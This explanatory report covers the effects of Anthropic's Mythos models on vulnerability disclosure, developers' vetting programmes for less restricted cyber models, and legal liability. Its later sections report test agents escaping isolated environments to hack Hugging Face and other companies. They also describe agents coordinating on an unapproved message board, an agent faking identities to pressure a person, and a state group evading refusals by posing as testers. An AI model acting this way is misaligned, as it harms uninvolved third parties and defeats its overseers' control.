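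The credits for individual flaws also suggest that early access was not the only cause of the rise. The average Glasswing firm's own team found about 4 published flaws a month before access and 32 afterwards, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders, most of whom had no access to Mythos Preview, rose from 18 to 54 a month and account for a larger share. Many came from people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Better public models may well have helped them.

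Anthropic did not choose the 13 firms at random. They are among the world's largest software makers and have big security teams. By contrast, five companies account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Mosk's method removes fixed differences of this kind, but it can't show that a small company would have benefited as much from the model.

### Did repairs keep up?

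Engineers could have fallen behind on fixes as more flaws were found. Mosk tested this with 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to 116 software makers, because the initiative records when each flaw was reported and fixed. The Glasswing firms became no slower relative to other companies, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also found that Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a flaw in Glasswing firms' software. The model may have helped, as Anthropic reported in June that many partners were using it to write patches.

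Repairs were already slow before the launch. The Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative within 90 days, and a typical repair took about 109 days. At that pace, most such flaws would miss Anthropic's new 30-day limit by a wide margin.

The test also leaves out unrepaired flaws, because Mosk can see only those that have been repaired and published. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. He concludes that repair work may be delaying disclosure of the rest.

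Some flaws will never appear in the public record, because a company that runs its own service can repair it without asking customers to install anything and so has little reason to publish. Anthropic says Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. In Mosk's data, Cloudflare published none in April and May and about one a month after that. Disclosure counts are therefore more informative about firms that sell software than about banks or cloud companies, and they probably understate what the model found. Mosk's comparison also includes Cloudflare among the 26 firms outside China that supposedly had no early access. Cloudflare publishes too few flaws to distort the comparison much, but other companies on the list may also have had access.

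### Did attackers use fewer flaws?

Mosk took the dates of known attacks from catalogues kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and by the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall without any change in attacks, so the drop does not by itself show a gain in safety. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. If it then publishes another 1,200 that no attacker uses, the share drops to 0.64%, but its customers still face the same 14 dangerous flaws. In another version of his main estimate, which gives more weight to the biggest firms, Mosk finds that disclosures tripled. With no change in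 attacks, tripling would cut the share from 1.4% to less than 0.5%, which is enough to produce the whole fall.

The number of published flaws that attackers used is a better measure than the share, and Mosk found no clear change in the number. The Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. The share fell, which he attributes to dilution as the firms published more flaws overall, and he calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

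There is also less evidence on the more important questions. Estimates exclude firms with no flaws of the relevant kind, as well as recent flaws that attackers have not yet had the full one or three months to exploit.

| Result | Compared with | Firms in the estimate, Glasswing included | Flaws published up to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | Chinese firms | 280 | September 2026 | up about 120% |
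| Disclosures | 26 large firms outside China | 39 | May 2026 | up about 40% |
| Share used within a month | Chinese firms | 62 | August 2026 | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Share used within three months | 26 large firms outside China | 32 | May 2026 | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share that were zero-days | Chinese firms | 59 | June 2026 | down 0.8 points from 1.2% |
| Number used within three months | 26 large firms outside China | 18 | May 2026 | no clear change |
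| Number of zero-days | 26 large firms outside China | 14 | May 2026 | no clear change |

The comparison with Chinese firms rests on very few attacks. Attackers used only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms', so two or three more cases could shift the result noticeably. The results also depend on the period chosen. The fall is statistically significant relative to the Chinese firms over one month but not three, and relative to the 26 other firms over three months but not one.

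The finding of no change in the number of flaws exploited within three months covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch, before the big rise in disclosures over the summer. It is also imprecise, since the margin of error allows for anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%.

The share of the Glasswing firms' published flaws that were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already using them at publication, fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the other group. The number of zero-days, about four a month across all the Glasswing firms, did not clearly change. The share would fall if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, but adding thousands of flaws found by scanning code also lowers it almost automatically. People often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas scans usually find flaws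 that nobody has used yet.

Mosk thinks a real fall could still come. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so repairs made this year would show up in later figures. For now, the results support only the claim that the model found flaws attackers were not using. Finding such flaws is necessary for repairs to prevent attacks, but it does not show that any attack was prevented.

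Mosk found no sign that the additional disclosures led to more attacks, which is mildly encouraging. Attacks should have increased, because a public scoring system that predicts how likely attackers are to use each new flaw rated the additional flaws as dangerous as earlier ones. His explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the most rewarding flaws. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 firms outside China, so attackers did have more to choose from.

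That limit on attackers' time may not last. Mosk's data cover a period when defenders had the stronger tool and attackers mostly did not. They end on 28 October, about a week before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to everyone.

### Who was left out?

Independent researchers had reported many of the flaws that large companies fix. They did not get Mythos Preview in April and then had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code found 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the record of researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other companies outside China.

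So these researchers kept looking for flaws but shifted some of their attention to software makers without access to the model. The change per person was small because most researchers find few flaws. The 981 who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code averaged about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before April, since these researchers' finds in Glasswing code had already fallen gradually during 2025.

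Mosk does not know how switching to smaller software makers affected researchers' income. Companies pay bounties for valid reports, and a researcher who switches may earn less for the same work. His figures for researchers end before October, when individuals became able to apply for vetted access.

Chinese and Russian firms remain excluded from early access. After the launch, flaws published in Chinese products rose 23%, from 157 to 193 a month, while the Glasswing firms' average roughly quadrupled. Chinese firms had their own, weaker AI models. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Too few Russian firms publish flaws in the CVE list to support a separate estimate.

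Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, although a private company imposed it. Owners of Chinese routers share the disadvantage wherever they live. Attackers use flaws in such devices to build large networks of infected machines, and the first evidence of this usually appears months after a flaw becomes public.

### Ten thousand found, how many fixed?

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from May, when it announced that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It gave no total for how many of these the partners had confirmed or repaired, but it did report some encouraging cases. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches.

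Anthropic separately scans open-source software itself, and has published a much fuller record of that work. The flaws it found are not part of the partners' 10,000. Anthropic last updated the figures on 2 November, and they cover every level of severity.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
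| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, and under 2% of all candidates. Not every flaw went through each stage in order. Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and only 1,862 came through the outside firms. Many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

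The outside firms confirmed 94% of the reported flaws they reviewed, so the model's accuracy is not the main problem. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws duplicated others on its own list.

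Outsiders have been harsher. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability data, checked the public list of findings after an update in late August. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he counted 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's own summary gave 421.

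He also found that Claude overrates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Earlier figures show the same tendency, though less strongly. By May, Anthropic and its outside firms had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and agreed with the rating for 62%. If the partners' count of 10,000 flaws is based on the model's own ratings, which is unclear from the announcement, the number of serious flaws could be thousands lower.

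Repairs are not catching up. Between the August and November updates, the list of candidates grew by about 11,800 and the number of patches by 208. In May, Anthropic gave several explanations for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within their 90-day window, and the count was probably too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. The 90-day explanation is now weaker, at least for the older reports.

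Delay also wastes work, because the longer a finding waits in the queue, the more likely it is that the flaw will be repaired before the maintainer receives the report. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which fits Anthropic's argument that other people increasingly find the same flaws.

Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who makes the fix. A company can repair its own code at once, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer and private correspondence, which a better model for finding flaws does little to speed up.

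Anthropic now offers maintainers more help. It includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, scans important projects for free, and gives eligible maintainers six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. The free scanning service sends its findings without human review, so maintainers have to check them themselves. The new deadlines do not apply to those findings.

Some serious flaws have already passed the old 90-day limit, three times the new one, without a public report (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). In November Anthropic told the maintainers of the affected software that it would publish the flaws after 30 more days. Any still unpatched by then will become public while users have no fix to install.

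## How do developers decide who gets the less restricted model?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide mainly based on who is applying. They check the applicant's identity, ask what the work is and require certain protections on the account. They then relax the model's cyber safeguards for that user and monitor what the user does. Someone who analyses malware can get through Anthropic's process in about two days, while a small firm that breaks into its clients' systems with their permission needs weeks and much more evidence.

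### Why the check falls on the person

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weak points. A tester and a criminal may both ask a model for a working exploit against the same server. The tester has a contract that permits the attack, but it isn't visible to the model. Anthropic's public models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work" because of this dual use, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reports the same reasoning at OpenAI, which holds that access should depend on who is using the tool, and not only on restrictions that apply to everyone.

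The models rarely flagged the intruder in the OALABS case, which shows how little a developer learns from the conversation alone. A stricter filter would have caught more of his sessions, but also more sessions by honest testers doing similar work.

An identity check gives the developer information from outside the conversation. The developer can trace someone who has shown a passport and withdraw access from a firm that misuses it. But knowing who a tester is does not show that a particular test is lawful. Anthropic asks companies' in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it has to take most of this promise about future tests on trust.

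### From application to withdrawal

An owner or administrator of an organisation's account sends Anthropic a single application on its behalf, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They then describe the organisation's security work, attest that it has the required security controls and accept the terms.

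The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. All include Mythos 5.2, the strongest model, but they differ in how much cyber work Anthropic unblocks. In the table below, a red team is a group that imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
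| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Many of the requirements protect the account, because anyone who steals an approved user's login gets the less restricted model without applying. Defense Access requires customers to use a second sign-in step and to replace their API keys (the codes that let a customer's software call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will also require a sign-in method that a fake login page can't capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

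Red Team applicants already need the stronger sign-in. They must also use company accounts and company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on centrally managed devices.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review in depth each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Applicants have to name the work that they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power company doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only the Defense tier. The organisations that Anthropic invited to Project Glasswing in the spring moved into the Specialized tier, which gives the widest access, without a new review for the current models.

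In most approved organisations, an administrator has to assign the access to particular staff or to a separate workspace before anyone can use it. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it fails), mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier, and it keeps its safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

Approved users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, a trade described in LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Anthropic stores enrolled users' data to look for misuse, and by default people can review what its automated systems flag. But organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme on their own systems with no retention, so Anthropic has no stored traffic to search if it later suspects them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access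 at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### How OpenAI and Google do it

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when it described GPT-5.3-Codex as its most cyber-capable reasoning model so far (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026)). In April, OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while about 40 organisations outside Anthropic's launch group were getting Mythos Preview. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, as Anthropic now admits individuals and OpenAI has added a stricter tier for its specialised models.

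OpenAI describes two tiers in the programme, which is now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue admits individuals and organisations for work such as malware analysis, incident response and patch testing. Daybreak Red admits only organisations, with a few exceptions, and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Even within Red, customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. They must also send their requests from approved networks by default, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026).

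According to OpenAI's set-up instructions, individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Once approved, they must turn the access on before making a request, or the standard safeguards apply.

OpenAI separates its tiers partly by model, whereas Anthropic gives all three tiers its strongest model. Users in OpenAI's Blue tier get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless their organisation has Red access.

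Blue and Red differ greatly in practice because OpenAI restricts requests in two ways. Filters outside the model screen them, and OpenAI trains the model to refuse some of them. Blue removes the filters but leaves the trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models answer advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Red, completed 95.0%.

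Blue therefore makes almost no difference for offensive work. The test consists of the kind of request that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it is not evidence against Blue for the work OpenAI recommends it for.

Google also put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, Riley reports.

### A five-person firm in Lisbon

Suppose a five-person penetration-testing firm in Lisbon wants Mythos 5.2 for client work. Being outside the United States does not exclude it, but the criteria Anthropic listed in October include the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel a customer to hand over access. A Portuguese firm would probably do better on these criteria than one in a country where the security services can demand access.

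The firm should get Defense Access within days if its paperwork is in order. That access lets it analyse malware and confirm flaws in its own systems, but does not cover penetration testing, the firm's main source of income.

Anthropic accepts applications for Red Team Access only from Enterprise and API customers. An applicant must also prove that it is a real testing firm. It can do this with one recent credit, in the firm's own name, for a published vulnerability, or with an accreditation from a body such as CREST, which certifies testing companies.

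A firm with neither can use a route for smaller companies. It must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. A firm of five could realistically employ two certified testers, but a firm that opened six months ago would not qualify for this route, however skilled its staff.

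The firm keeps its Defense Access while it waits for a decision. Red Team Access covers only internal work, so the firm needs another approval to use the model for clients. It would apply as a managed service, which means that its own staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report that the staff have checked. Anthropic aims to decide these cases in about a week. If the firm applied for one approval after the other and Anthropic met both targets, the firm could start client work after about three weeks, but Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are running late.

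The firm may still be unable to take on some work. It could not offer a tool that let clients prompt the model themselves, because Anthropic does not yet take applications for such products. If most of its clients were police forces or armies, Anthropic would be more cautious about admitting it at all. If a grid operator hired the firm for a test that Red Team Access blocks, the firm would need Specialized Access, and its application would go through a review that involves another country's government and has no target date.

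The firm would face a different difficulty with OpenAI. OpenAI allows approved users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which seems to describe penetration testing. But it also limits Daybreak to internal use and bars it from "customer-facing workflows". The firm would be wise to ask OpenAI before using Daybreak on a client's systems, and OpenAI might direct it to the separate partner programme.

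### Does vetting favour large firms?

Large companies received the strongest models first, and they find the later requirements easier to meet. An in-house red team can support its application with the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, or with a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. Most large companies already have something like this.

OpenAI's partner programme may widen the gap. Since June it has let security companies use OpenAI's models in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists partners including Accenture, IBM, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their clients do not automatically get direct access to the models, according to *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*. A hospital that wants to benefit from the models without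 applying for access therefore has a reason to hire one of these partners, while the firm in Lisbon is still waiting for approval. OpenAI concedes that "too many defenders still lack access".

Both developers have responded with funding and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) started a programme that sends engineers and its models to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

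This should help a water company that has no money for security. It does much less for a small testing firm that lacks a certificate or a long enough history. Those requirements are hard to drop, because anyone can register a company in an afternoon and call it a security firm. Asking for a year's trading and a client reference is a fairly easy way to make that harder. The objection is right about the effect of these requirements, but developers could remove it only by checking small applicants more closely themselves, which takes staff and time.

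### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

Cyber defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading developers' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block.

Developers respond that most defenders don't need the blocked material. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. For those who need more, approval can be quick. One researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), says he was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon under the earlier version of Anthropic's programme. He sees the block and the approval as results of the same system, before and after he was identified.

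His case is encouraging, but it is only one example. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still stop permitted work in every tier, even after approval. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that only vetted customers could use. Researchers complained of persistent refusals. In OpenAI's test, the model completed only 57.3% of the requests, while its successor completed 95.0%.

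None of these percentages is a false positive rate. To measure that, a developer would have to know which blocked requests came from people with permission, and it can't tell that from the requests. The filters also affect users unevenly. A criminal whom they stop can turn to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks in AISI's tests, but a bank's security team may have to follow company rules about which models it can use.

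### Decisions without appeal

A firm that is refused access can lose work, and the developer that refuses it also wrote the criteria. In August OpenAI told applicants that its verification did not allow retries or appeals. Its support staff could not overturn a result or explain it in any detail.

According to the same notice, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the people affected. It apologised and invited those it had emailed to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Some of them may never have qualified, but anyone who did lost a working tool because of OpenAI's mistake and had to prove their eligibility again.

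Anthropic is more accommodating. It describes the evidence it wants in some detail, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps a firm whose application was weak, but it is of little use to one refused because of its country or clients. The firm can't change those in a week, and Anthropic will also judge the new application.

The argument that a developer is free to choose its customers, and that a refused firm can go to a rival, was weak in April, when only a few companies had such models. It is stronger now that the firm can also download K3.1 Pro, though it then has to pay for the hardware and do without the developer's support. But criminals can download the same model, which weakens the case for vetting. As open models catch up, vetting does less harm to firms that are wrongly refused, but it also gives less protection against criminals.

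Government involvement does not obviously solve the problem. US officials take part in decisions on Specialized Access, so the decisions are not left entirely to a private company, but a foreign applicant has even less influence over the US government than over Anthropic. An accreditation body shared by all developers could at least spare firms from proving the same things to each developer.

### When the gatekeeper is the weak point

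Vetting customers achieves little if outsiders can get the model, or the customers' secrets, from the developer. Vetting also makes the developer a more attractive target. Anthropic stores the conversations of most approved users, and a tester's conversations may describe unpatched flaws in a client's network. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the amount held in one place.

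The evidence that an outsider has gained access to Mythos itself is weak, because it is a second-hand account of an unconfirmed report. Machine Herald (2026), a site with machine-written news, cites a TechCrunch article that mentioned an unauthorised group reportedly getting access despite Anthropic's restrictions.

Checking applicants could not have prevented a serious incident at OpenAI in July, because no customer was involved. Agents in the company's own test environments broke into Hugging Face while working on a task they had been given. Approved customers face the same danger, because an honest tester may give an agent a lawful task and find that it has attacked a system outside the agreed targets.

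OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within those targets and tested it in a set-up based partly on the July incident. The test gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. Riley reports that, without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Testers saw no violations with the instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use. OpenAI is now opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model with the higher rate, to every Daybreak Red customer.

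## When does the developer answer for harm?

Under present law, a developer faces the most legal risk for harm its models cause in its own tests and the least for harm a stranger causes with them. The risk is somewhere in between when an approved customer's agent attacks the wrong company. In the United States, the victim's usual claim in all three cases is negligence. The victim must prove four elements: the developer owed the victim a duty of care, the developer breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

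### A stranger misuses the model

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The group told the model it was doing defensive security testing and had it do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The group broke into a few of the organisations. Suppose one of them sued Anthropic.

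American courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, but they make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct created a foreseeable risk. A developer that publishes its model's scores on hacking tests would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee the model being used for hacking, so a victim has a fair argument that the developer owed them a duty of care.

To prove breach, the victim would have to show that better safeguards were practical. The OALABS case, in which GPT-5.2 rarely objected to the hacker's requests, would help a claimant against OpenAI. But no filter stops every user who lies, and stricter filters also block honest testers. Releasing a dangerous model is not automatically a breach. The law firm CMS notes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that California's frontier-model law requires large developers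 to assess and reduce catastrophic risks but does not forbid them from releasing a model that carries such risks.

Causation is the hardest element to prove. The attacker's decision to commit a crime comes between the developer's conduct and the loss, and the developer can argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the spies' tools were mostly open source, and that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords. Since November, developers have also been able to argue that anyone could have used the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Each open-weight model that catches up with closed models therefore weakens the claim against closed-model developers.

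A claim against the developer of an open-weight model is even harder when the attacker runs the model on their own machine. The developer then has none of the records that, with a closed model, may tie a session to a break-in, and the victim may never learn which model was used.

The type of loss can also defeat a negligence claim. Many US states do not let a claimant recover financial losses in negligence unless there was also an injury or damage to property. A patient hurt when hackers shut down a hospital would meet this requirement more easily than a retailer that lost a week's sales.

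### A customer's agent attacks the wrong company

Sophos, a security company, warns that giving an agent permission to attack one target "does not bound where it goes", so an agent testing a company's own systems may move on to the company's suppliers. For example, a bank's approved red team could run an agent on a less restricted model, and the agent could break into the firm that handles the bank's payroll.

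The payroll firm would probably sue the bank first. Kolochenko, quoted by ImmuniWeb, says that a company using such a tool is "fully liable" even if someone else built the model, and that the company may then sue the developer. That is one lawyer's prediction, and a court could well divide the blame.

If the payroll firm sues the developer as well, causation is easier to prove than in the espionage case, because no criminal intervened between the model and the harm. The damage is also easy to trace, though the rule on purely financial losses still applies. Breach is the hardest element to prove, because the bank and the developer both had some control and each will blame the other. The bank chose the targets, wrote the instructions and limited the agent's network access, while the developer trained the model and decided which safeguards to lift.

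The developer's own tests may provide the best evidence. In OpenAI's test of whether models keep to their assigned targets, GPT-5.6-Cyber did much worse than the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in the United States, but a court that treats it as one often considers whether the maker had a safer practical design. GPT-6 Cyber appears to be such a design, yet OpenAI is opening the older model to more customers. OpenAI could argue that it deliberately made the test harsher than ordinary work, so the results exaggerate the risk.

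### When the developer's own models leave a test

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. The models took the test answers from Hugging Face's live database. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible.

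The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth, from January. Meta disclosed one on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Both companies had used the outside testing firm Irregular.

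| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it believed | Its test network was highly isolated, with no direct internet access | Irregular's test systems had no internet access | Irregular's test gave the model no internet access |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face, and the holders of four accounts on other services | Three organisations in the July report, and others in the January incident | One other company |
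| What it did next | Tightened controls on its infrastructure, shut down the research prototype involved, and promised more monitoring of internal tests | Stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, then added monitoring and set requirements for outside testers | Began an investigation and promised a report |

The harm varied widely. In the incident that Anthropic considered the most damaging of its first three, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic said in a later assessment that the model also deleted records. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed nothing.

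Two of the four elements are fairly easy to prove here. A company that runs hacking tests owes ordinary care to the people whose systems the tests might affect, and its logs show what the model did. The evidence of breach is also strong. Anthropic lists precautions that might have prevented its incidents, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the test ran. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent posting on an unapproved message board (Jackson and Ford, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026). Investigators later found about 1,200 agents using such a board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

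OpenAI can answer that posting messages is very different from breaking into another company, and that it had built barriers that its models got past. Anthropic and Meta can argue that their contractor, Irregular, was at fault. Hiring a contractor often protects a company from liability for the contractor's mistakes, but US courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. Anthropic described its own error as a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement is about engineering, and a court need not read it as an admission of liability.

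Damage is the hardest element, mainly because the losses so far seem small and the victims have shown little interest in suing. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Booth calls the immediate consequences of the Hugging Face breach limited, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue. Anthropic and Irregular did not answer questions about possible legal action by the other victims, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. A public-interest law group has sued OpenAI in a California state court over the Hugging Face attack (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), but the group was not itself hacked, so it may struggle to show a loss of its own.

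In a similar incident during the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, one agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. Ortutay reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. A negligence claim would therefore start with the institute, which set those conditions, rather than with the developers.

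### What the word "rogue" leaves out

Many news reports said that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski call this unhelpful because it draws attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex routes through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes the same objection. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, which he said would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

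The criticism is right about responsibility but oversimplifies how the models behaved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic also revised its account. In July it accepted that Claude had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards whatever let the model finish its task. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its actions when it was made clearer that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

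These findings don't excuse the developers. A company that knows its model tends to ignore such evidence has more reason to contain it, and Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour before the incidents. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, but approved customers get less of this protection.

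### Why hacking charges are unlikely

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must show the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told a model to attack a real company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current CFAA to bring a charge.

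An accident is not always a defence. Robert Morris was convicted under the CFAA after his 1988 worm unintentionally disabled much of the early internet. But he had designed the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas the developers thought their models were attacking imitation systems.

The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks this defence works only once, because after several incidents a developer knows what its agents can do. He has a point about carelessness, but it is less clear that he is right about intent, because a developer can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular agent is entering someone's computer at that moment. Repeated incidents would strengthen a negligence claim more than a criminal charge.

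Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating a break-in can count towards that sum, so many victims would qualify. But they too must show intentional access, and the statute bars civil claims over the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

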